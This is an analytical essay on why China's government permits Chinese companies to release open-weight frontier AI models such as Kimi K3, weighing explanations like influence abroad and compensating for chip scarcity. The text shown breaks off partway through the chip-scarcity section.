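# Why authoritarian governments might permit open-weight frontier models

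## What it means for a government to permit open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI system whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have published a series of such models that trail the best American systems by months. The leading American developers keep their strongest models on their own servers. The government of China, a one-party state that censors the press and the internet, has allowed the Chinese releases. Observers disagree about why an authoritarian government (one that restricts political speech and that voters cannot remove in free elections) would do so. Most of the evidence comes from China, so it may not apply to other authoritarian governments.

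### Weights and degrees of openness

A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the model text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights. Anyone with the weights file and a machine large enough to run it therefore has the model.

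Developers differ in how much of a model they release. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes closed, open-weight and open-source models. Customers can reach closed models only through the developer's app or API (a paid connection through which outside software uses a model on the provider's servers). Developers of open-source models publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

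Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a typical case. Moonshot consistently calls it "open weight", not "open source", as Willison (2026) noted, and the licence explains why. A company may use K3 internally for free but must strike a deal with Moonshot before selling the model as a service, according to Interconnected. Moonshot also keeps the training data private. China's leader, Xi Jinping, praised "open source" that same month, but Chinese companies mostly supply open weights, so foreign users still cannot tell what went into the models.

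### What a downloader gains, and what nobody can take back

An API customer sends text to the provider and gets text back. The provider can log the requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight or close the account. Someone who downloads the weights is free of these controls. They can run the model offline, train it further on their own data, and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. They can also remove its safeguards. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi expected the worst users to do this as soon as the weights came out.

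Possession of the weights also appeals to a security-minded state. A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) takes this argument from Chinese legal scholars and concludes that only possession of the weights lets government, financial and military users work entirely offline on classified material.

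The same property makes publication irreversible. The developer of a closed model can patch it or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. Once weights are public, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them or track the modified copies. Copies spread quickly. On the day Moonshot uploaded K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Cheung and Wang report that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A government can still punish the company or forbid its own citizens to use the file after the upload, but it has to decide whether to permit the release beforehand.

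Moonshot sells access to a model before releasing its weights, which leaves a short interval for that decision. K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American testing institutes published on 23 July, found that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing could therefore use the model for eleven days before the weights came out, and they had a public warning about it for the last four. This doesn't prove that anyone there reviewed K3, but it is hard to believe that they didn't know about the release.

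K3 is free to download but expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, and the chips have to hold nearly all of that in fast memory, with room left for the computation itself. K3 does not fit on a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. It needs newer machines with 288 gigabytes of memory per chip. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity in the millions of dollars.

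Hardware cost is a lower barrier than it looks. Anyone can rent the model from a company that hosts it, though the host can then monitor use and refuse requests, as any API provider can. Small models also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier or less. Hardware cost therefore keeps most people from running the newest model privately for a while, but similar capability soon reaches hardware they can afford.

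### Permitting, promoting and requiring

A government permits the open release of models when it could stop the release but does not. It promotes release when it rewards companies with money, praise or public contracts for publishing their models, and requires release when it forbids companies to keep their models closed. Each policy needs a different explanation. For example, a state might permit release out of indifference, but it would promote release only if it wanted models to be published.

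China's approach to open-weight models falls between permitting and promoting them. Xi has called for openness in speeches, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models, but was not the only cause and might not last. Nothing suggests that the government requires companies to release their weights. ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases without any visible penalty.

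Saying that Beijing permitted the open release of K3 and its predecessors assumes that it could have blocked them. Webster has no doubt that it could have, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see any of these releases as an unacceptable risk. Other governments cannot make that decision for Beijing. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release.

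The most direct way for a government to control the release of weights is to require a licence to publish them. China has detailed rules for AI services offered to the public at home, but comparable rules for weights are still only a proposal. Legal scholars are discussing "tiered governance", which would allow free release of ordinary models and ban release of the most sensitive, but Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that it had not reached legislation. Export law could also restrict release, since a state may treat a file that foreigners can download as a transfer of technology. China already keeps a catalogue of technologies whose transfer abroad is prohibited or needs a licence, and in October 2026 it published a draft that would add AI technologies.

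Beijing can also act without any new rule. The commerce ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models, also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, Cheung and Wang write, and officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, is an example of how far such pressure can go. Meta bought the company for $2 billion in December 2025. Regulators summoned Manus's two founders to Beijing in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving the country, according to KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*. In April the state planning agency cancelled the completed sale through its security review of foreign investment, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported. The dispute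 was over ownership, not weights, but a state that can undo such a sale and hold the founders in the country can presumably also persuade a company not to release its weights.

Travel controls now extend well beyond Manus. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States. By May 2026 people working on strategically important projects needed official permission to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The affected companies include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish model weights.

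### The releases and the gap

How much China has permitted depends on how good the models were when they were released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers the most consistent measure. It defines a model's lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index and when its weights became public. It covers three of the releases below, and the figures for the rest come from other measures.

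- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, from a startup in Hangzhou. Lag of 130 days.
- November 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it the most capable Chinese model so far and still behind the American leaders. A week earlier Epoch AI had put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months.
- April 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. On a public index, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured 2.2 months.
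- June 2026: GLM-5.2, from Zhipu. Lag of 3.4 months on yaroslavvb's measure.
- 27 July 2026: Kimi K3. Lag of 95 days.
- 4 November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had put on sale twelve days earlier. Lag of 64 days, which had grown to 93 by 3 December because no stronger open-weight model had appeared.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test, as the two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. Developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, towards benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which pooled 17 benchmarks in May 2026, found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the time of R1, but on Raschka's index K3.1 Pro came closer than R1 did, so even the direction of the trend is in dispute. Recent Chinese releases are probably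 two to four months behind on public indexes, and roughly double that on harder or unseen tasks. Raschka notes that American labs may also have had stronger models that they hadn't released.

In judging what a government permits, a model's absolute capability matters at least as much as the gap between Chinese and American models. Each of these models was more capable than the one before, and Beijing allowed the release of each. K3 in particular unsettled American policymakers because they had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described.

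### Is there a puzzle?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, responded to K3 the day after its launch. He judged it about as good at coding as the best public models of early 2026. He wrote that he was surprised the Chinese state still allowed the release of models this good, though he might accept the risk himself. He attributed about 75% of the explanation to "strategic blindness", meaning that he thinks the Communist Party does not take seriously the prospect of AI that matches human abilities across the board. He attributed the other 25% or so to a shortage of computing capacity for serving customers and to China's habit of exporting aggressively.

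The percentages are a guess, and Ball's employer sells closed models that compete with K3, as The Decoder observed. thezvi agrees with Ball that Beijing underrates advanced AI but does not share his surprise. thezvi regards K3 as a calculated risk that a country in China's position could be expected to take, and thinks the harder decision will come with the next round of models.

Webster objects to the question because calling China's permission of open-weight models a puzzle implies there was good reason to expect a crackdown. He suspects this expectation rests on an outsider's theory of how Chinese leaders see threats, or on a belief that those leaders are coming to think like Western AI safety researchers. He compares this to American scholars spending decades asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer, instead of studying how its politics worked.

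I think Webster is right about the surprise, which reflects Ball's picture of the Party as much as the Party itself. But there is still a question of why Beijing will stop an AI researcher at the border and cancel a foreign takeover, yet let the same industry give its best models to anyone with an internet connection. Webster spends most of his article asking why Beijing treats these cases differently and which events might change that.

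There are five competing explanations of what that difference is, and more than one can be partly true. The first is that open release gives China influence by putting its technology, and the standards that come with it, into the hands of developers abroad. The second is that open release makes up for scarce chips, since American export controls leave Chinese companies short of hardware and publishing the weights lets others supply it. The third is that the companies chose openness for their own commercial reasons and the state had no strong reason to interfere. The fourth is that the Party controls speech through platforms, identity checks and the regulation of online services, so a downloadable model does little to weaken that control. The fifth is that the present permission is provisional and likely to narrow once models become capable enough to threaten China itself.

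## The view that open release buys influence abroad

Beijing tries to keep its researchers and startups from leaving China but allows its models to be released openly. This is less odd if open release is a form of foreign policy. China loses capability when a researcher emigrates or Meta buys a startup, whereas a published model remains available to China and can also win it influence abroad. Chinese legal scholars make this argument openly, and several Western analysts think it describes what the leadership is doing.

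### From a free model to a Chinese standard

Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei set out this view in *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From Open-Source Code to Open Weights"), a June 2026 journal article. They give three strategic reasons for publishing weights: to spread a Chinese technical ecosystem, to defend security and sovereignty, and to gain ground in a contest over legal rules. In Cheung and Wang's translation, Zhang describes powerful open-weight models as a "digital public good" and expects countries that adopt them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

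Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则). A government that exports its rules directly has to persuade others to sign something, whereas a foreign developer who picks a Chinese model because it is good and free gets the rules along with it. For example, if a health ministry builds an assistant for its clinics on Alibaba's Qwen, its engineers will probably use the tests and safety procedures that Chinese developers wrote for Qwen, because those already exist. The ministry may later copy them into its purchasing rules, without having to agree with Beijing about anything. Zhang thinks this method lasts longer and persuades better than exporting rules on their own.

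Open release can buy influence abroad only if foreign developers prefer Chinese models. Price is one reason they might. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that K3 is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. American companies also offer little competition among large open models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compared the largest open models that each country's labs released in each month of 2026. The Chinese maximum ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters, while the American one stayed below 130 billion in five of the seven months (Zhang Weilan, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, 2026). Size is only a rough guide to capability, but the difference is large.

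Developers then have to build on the models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes an example from Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, in which a startup could train a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2 using its own tools. Because it has paid for that training, the startup has some reason to stay with Kimi when the next version appears.

On this view, developers abroad who build on Chinese open models come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Alibaba gives Qwen away and sells the cloud computing to run it on. Kotasthane and colleagues write that its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, in significant part because of developers who build on free Qwen models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecoms. It argues that China gives away the weights and sells the "stack" around them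 (chips, cloud services and software), which leaves users dependent on China. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

The comparison with Huawei is weak because a telecoms network needs its manufacturer for parts and updates, while users of open weights can do without the developer. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing gains leverage from the critical positions Chinese companies hold in the AI infrastructure of several Asian, African and Latin American countries. But the independence that attracts users to open weights also makes it hard for China to keep those users.

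Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a solar panel generates power whatever its maker does later, but AI systems need new versions and technical support, so users who want to stay current have to go back to a supplier. Whether they return to the same one depends on what it costs to rewrite applications, retrain adapted models and move to other servers. They judge that these costs are not yet high enough to keep companies from switching once the free models stop being an advantage.

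An open model can bring China prestige even if no other country depends on it. Because anyone can test the model, it shows that China can compete at the frontier and that other governments need not rely on American suppliers. DeepSeek-R1 did both in January 2025, when its release wiped roughly $1 trillion off technology shares. Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the Party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think officials recognised its diplomatic value from the worldwide reaction. If they are right, influence explains why Beijing kept permitting open models much better than it explains why companies began publishing them.

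### What Beijing has promised and built

Chinese officials were offering poorer countries help with AI well before R1. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for working with developing countries and helping them to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to development and national sovereignty, as Basu recounts. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI in July 2025 and said that China actively promotes open-source development, China Daily reported. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, called in its "AI+" action plan for helping countries of the Global South to strengthen their AI capabilities.

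Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot put K3 on sale. In *Full text*, the official English version, Xi (2026) called for closer coordination on "governance rules and technical standards". That is close to what Zhang and Xu hope for, although Xi presented it as a matter of consensus and stressed the role of the United Nations. He also pledged that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, open AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and give 30 countries the use of a weather-warning system, but he did not pledge any models.

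The same speech celebrated the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed the day before. Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos were among them, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists its priorities as building capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. The matching work includes jointly building "open-source ecosystems".

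SESEC counted 37 members soon after the launch: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November there were 38, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). A foreign ministry spokesman still described the organisation as under preparation at that point, so it can hardly have spread any standards yet.

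Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development lender that China founded just over a decade ago. In both cases Beijing set up an institution to provide resources to poorer countries before Washington or anyone else proposed an alternative. The AIIB mainly offered finance, which takes years to arrange, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models that are already available. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He cites the New Development Bank as another precedent and expects China to pay for much of WAICO's work.

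Unlike a bank, which can refuse a loan, China can't withhold Qwen or K3 from a country that stays out of WAICO. It can still ration help with adapting the models, technical support and computing capacity, and Kotasthane and colleagues think Beijing may eventually reserve such help for members. The AIIB's history is also a reason not to expect too much of WAICO. The bank now has 110 shareholders, though the United States and Japan declined to join, and Oman Observer describes it as complementary to the established financial order, with half of its financing done in partnership. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far seems mostly to bring together projects China was already running with individual countries.

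### The slogan "open source and openness"

Some newspapers read Xi's speech as an endorsement of open-source models because he asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* traces the wording to a set phrase, "open source and openness" (开源开放), which first appeared in 2017 with China's first official AI policy document, before anything like ChatGPT existed. State media have used the phrase for cloud computing and data sets, and Xinhua applied it to AI chip architecture as recently as March 2026.

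Chinese can distinguish "open-source" from "open-weight", as Zhang and Xu's title does, although The Strategist says it does not. But Xi used only the broad phrase, and a government could honour it by encouraging the release of data sets, developer tools and small models while the strongest models stayed closed. Alex He writes that neither Xi's speech, the conference chair's statement nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models. In the statement, the chair even asked governments to respect companies' own choices.

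Less senior officials have been more specific. One promised at the conference that China would "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would firmly promote open-source AI that benefits everyone, and also spoke of aligning governance rules and technical standards with other countries, according to Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Neither official promised that the open models would be China's best.

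Even a vague slogan may sway companies. Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.7 closed, but two days after Xi's speech it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason. It may have been, but Moonshot had just won worldwide attention with K3, which would have been reason enough for Alibaba to open its model.

### What the adoption figures count

Supporters of the influence theory cite download figures most. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41% over the year to July 2026, more than any other country's. Zhang Weilan reports that Qwen passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227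 million for Meta's. Guangming Online and Zhang's outlet both belong to the Party's media system, although the underlying data come from Hugging Face, which is based in New York.

The totals are hard to reconcile. Chatham House, also writing in August 2026, cites nearly one billion downloads of Qwen since the family began, a third of what Zhang Weilan reports for six months alone. The sources are presumably counting different things. Software that fetches a model again every time a server restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it for all its customers adds one. The download shares are also based on the developer's nationality, so they include downloads by Chinese users and give little indication of how much of the demand is foreign.

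Derivative models, which people make by modifying published weights, are better evidence that developers are building something. The Qwen team claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in August 2026, three times the figure cited in March. Kotasthane and colleagues, who use a count of 200,000, add that roughly 40% of new language-model derivatives on Hugging Face start from Qwen. But a derivative can be a carefully trained medical system or a hobbyist's compressed copy that nobody else uses. The count also omits companies that adapt Qwen privately, and these probably matter most commercially.

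OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, measures the text they process in tokens (fragments of words). Chinese open models' share of those tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025, according to a study of OpenRouter's data that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. In the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, Chinese models of all kinds, not only open ones, handled about half of the tokens (34.25 trillion of 69 trillion). Zhang Weilan wrongly presents this as a share of global AI use. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, often on price, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures do show that developers who can switch freely between models often choose Chinese ones.

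Some governments have also chosen Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek, according to Guangming Online. A choice like Singapore's is better evidence of influence than download counts, because a public body has to justify it and then maintain the result. But Singapore trained the model further for its own region, which allowed it to change some of what Alibaba had built in.

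### Chinese models in scientific research

Scientific papers can show who the users are. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or had used ChatGPT to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that had used a model in the research itself. About 40% of them used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. Dunivin concentrated on these because their authors had chosen a particular family, whereas studies that compare many models include whichever are well known.

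In the first half of 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those, 61% used a Chinese one, so a little over a quarter of single-family papers relied on a Chinese open-weight family. Qwen made up 83% of the Chinese selections. GPT models still had 44% of single-family papers, down from 81% in 2023. Meta's Llama, once the standard open choice, fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6%.

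The 61% figure makes foreign adoption look greater than it is, because much of the use is inside China. Dunivin estimated the probability that a paper would use a Chinese open-weight family in 2026, adjusting for date and research field. It was 37.1% for papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution and 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group were twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open model (18.5%). Still, their probability of using a Chinese one was only 0.3% in 2023, so foreign use has grown very quickly.

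Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 Qwen papers, and the gaps are concentrated among recent papers by people with Chinese names. China's share of Qwen's scientific users may therefore be even higher than its share of the identified papers. Papers also appear months after the work, and Dunivin could not tell whether authors chose a model for its price, its performance or its ability in Chinese.

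### Whether users adopt the norms

None of these measures bears on the last part of Zhang and Xu's theory, that users come to accept Chinese rules. Basu expects that most developing countries will not accept them. These countries buy Chinese AI products selectively and attend Chinese seminars, but they also deal with the European Union and the United States. Many see value in human-rights safeguards that Beijing's approach leaves out. Basu bases this expectation partly on the failure of Chinese and Russian diplomacy over the past decade to win general support for state control of the internet.

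Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later, 29 governments signed up to WAICO. But few governments would refuse the principles in its founding agreement (the UN Charter, national sovereignty, AI that benefits everyone), and a country's use of Chinese models is a poor guide to whether it joins. Singapore built on Qwen and is not on SESEC's list of members. Neither is India, where companies have been switching to Chinese models to cut costs, as Kotasthane and colleagues note. Belarus and Russia joined, but they already shared Beijing's view of state control. Taiwan is developing its own model to depend less on Chinese ones, according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's collection.

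Blablová replies that norms may spread through infrastructure and the integration of models rather than through documents. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, makes a similar argument about institutions, which train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards, and over time shape what counts as best practice. On this account, a government's engineers and regulators would use Chinese defaults for long enough that the defaults became the rules, without the government ever announcing that it had adopted Beijing's vision. This is plausible but hard to disprove, since the theory predicts that there will be no visible endorsement.

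Someone in Nairobi who downloads Qwen has no dealings with Chinese regulators. The model may refuse or slant certain political topics, as Basu warns, but that limits what it writes and does not set a technical standard. The software around the model is more likely to spread Chinese rules, especially software for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. DeepSeek released a framework for running agents, called Harness, in August 2026. A month earlier, China's internet regulator had published an initiative on the global governance of agents. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, lists among its open questions which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. If Chinese frameworks became the usual way to connect agents to code and databases, Zhang and Xu would have a real example of technology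 spreading rules.

The political changes so far are hard to credit to open models. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction without popular models. But the Chinese-sponsored UN resolution passed by consensus in 2024, before R1 made Chinese models famous. Internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia, but Basu attributes this mainly to each country's domestic politics.

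There are clearer signs of influence in the United States, though not of the kind Zhang and Xu describe. Zhang Weilan reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups wrote to the US government to oppose restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The startups wanted to keep a cheap input and had no interest in Chinese rules, but their lobbying still benefits Beijing. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) found that both countries' AI action plans now call for open models, a change of direction for the United States. They urge Washington to support open models more strongly to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own. A democracy can evidently want open models for influence too, so the motive has little to do with China being a one-party state.

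## The view that open release makes up for scarce chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights a deliberate response to the resulting chip shortage, though they also see a diplomatic motive. On their account, publishing models helps a country that cannot get enough hardware because developers elsewhere run and improve the models at their own expense, and domestic chipmakers can tune their products to real models. Ministries, banks and the military can use AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. Cheap open models may also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

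### How short of chips China is

Cheung and Wang write that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of American compute. But in the extracts from the leaked minutes of that meeting printed in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put the gap at roughly two years and added that the work had taken only a twentieth of American compute. Zhang Yushuo, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, took this as a comparison with the leading American companies. So the 5% probably describes what DeepSeek needed to get its results, not China's share of the hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that institutions that invested in the company said they were genuine.

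According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Large models usually activate only some of their parameters for each word. Liang estimated that the largest models activate about 800 billion, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it was raising.

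National spending shows a similar gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion in 2025. China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. The forecast for 2026 was more than $400 billion for the American companies and no growth for the Chinese ones. But Bank of America estimated Chinese spending in 2025 at $98 billion, which would reduce the American lead from about ninefold to less than fourfold. Luong does not list ByteDance among the companies behind the lower figure, which may explain some of the difference. Of the 2025 training runs that Luong lists, the largest American one, for xAI's Grok 4, used 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

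Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The shortage has causes besides export controls. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs also lack capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the shortage may be Beijing's own choice. According to Ofonagoro's *Jensen Huang*, the Nvidia chief executive's 2026 visit to China with President Trump gave no indication of whether China would let in the company's H200 chips. China also leaves some of its hardware unused. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia,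 where provincial governments offered to cut power bills by up to half, were running at 20–30% of capacity in 2025.

### Other people's servers and other people's work

A language model needs compute for training and again every time someone uses it. Publishing the weights doesn't reduce the compute needed to train that model, but whoever downloads it supplies the compute to run it. When a company in California runs Kimi K3 on American servers, Moonshot needs no chips to serve it, and those servers can contain Nvidia chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy. Open release therefore eases the developer's shortage of servers as well as China's.

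It is unclear how much open release eases the national chip shortage, because people who run private copies don't report it. Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and that other hosts can't make a profit at those prices because their costs are higher. If he is right, customers who don't need a private copy will mostly use DeepSeek's own servers, which limits how much open release relieves the demand on its scarce chips. He also said that he wanted others to run the models and worried only that they would do it badly.

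Outside developers can improve open models, not only run them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official releases with versions that developers made by training them further. On standard benchmarks, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals at every model size. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so China gets the least outside help with large models, where it is furthest behind. A modified version benefits the original developer only if its makers publish it and the developer learns from it.

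There are clearer examples of Chinese companies helping each other. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate R1's reasoning and claims that the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 this was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, according to Luong. Neither company had to pay for training the underlying model. This matters because too many Chinese companies spread their resources thinly building the same thing, as Liang complained in the question session translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

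Jin and colleagues also tested whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted GitHub forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 on the Chinese side and 0.012 on the American side. The difference was greatest when the announcement restricted access to chips. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

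These results are consistent with the scarcity explanation but do not establish it. The October 2022 controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, which would have drawn Chinese developers to language models anyway, although the later rounds of controls did not coincide with that release. Forks also reflect programmers' interests rather than officials' decisions, and Beijing was already encouraging open-source software before the controls.

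### Tuning chips to published models

A chip's usefulness depends on the software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for it. Nvidia has developed its software, CUDA, over many years, and developers have written much of the world's AI code for it. Liang said that companies used to buy Chinese chips and then find they could not use them. If a model's weights and design are public, a chipmaker's engineers can see which calculations it performs, write fast routines for them, and check the results against the same model running on Nvidia hardware.

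DeepSeek and Huawei have gone furthest with this. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend supernodes (large groups of linked chips) supported the model, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. According to Zhang Yushuo's account of the minutes, a programming language called TileLang makes it quicker to write routines for chips other than Nvidia's, with a performance loss of only 1–2%.

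Liang said that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to help Huawei build up this software. He estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip, and that they arrive two years later. He also put their useful life at about three years, compared with five for Nvidia's, because they use so much power. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. At that ratio, they equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips, or 8% of what Liang thinks a training run on the largest scale would take. He added that the bigger internet companies need Huawei more than DeepSeek does, since DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones American rules are meant to keep out of China.

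So far the tuning has done more for running models than for training them. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang told investors he wants to train more on domestic chips and expects Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still relied mainly on Nvidia. Better software gets more work out of each Huawei chip, but Liang says the bottleneck is how many chips Huawei can make.

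### Models that nobody can switch off

A state that fears losing access to foreign technology has reason to want model weights it can keep. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", in Cheung and Wang's translation.

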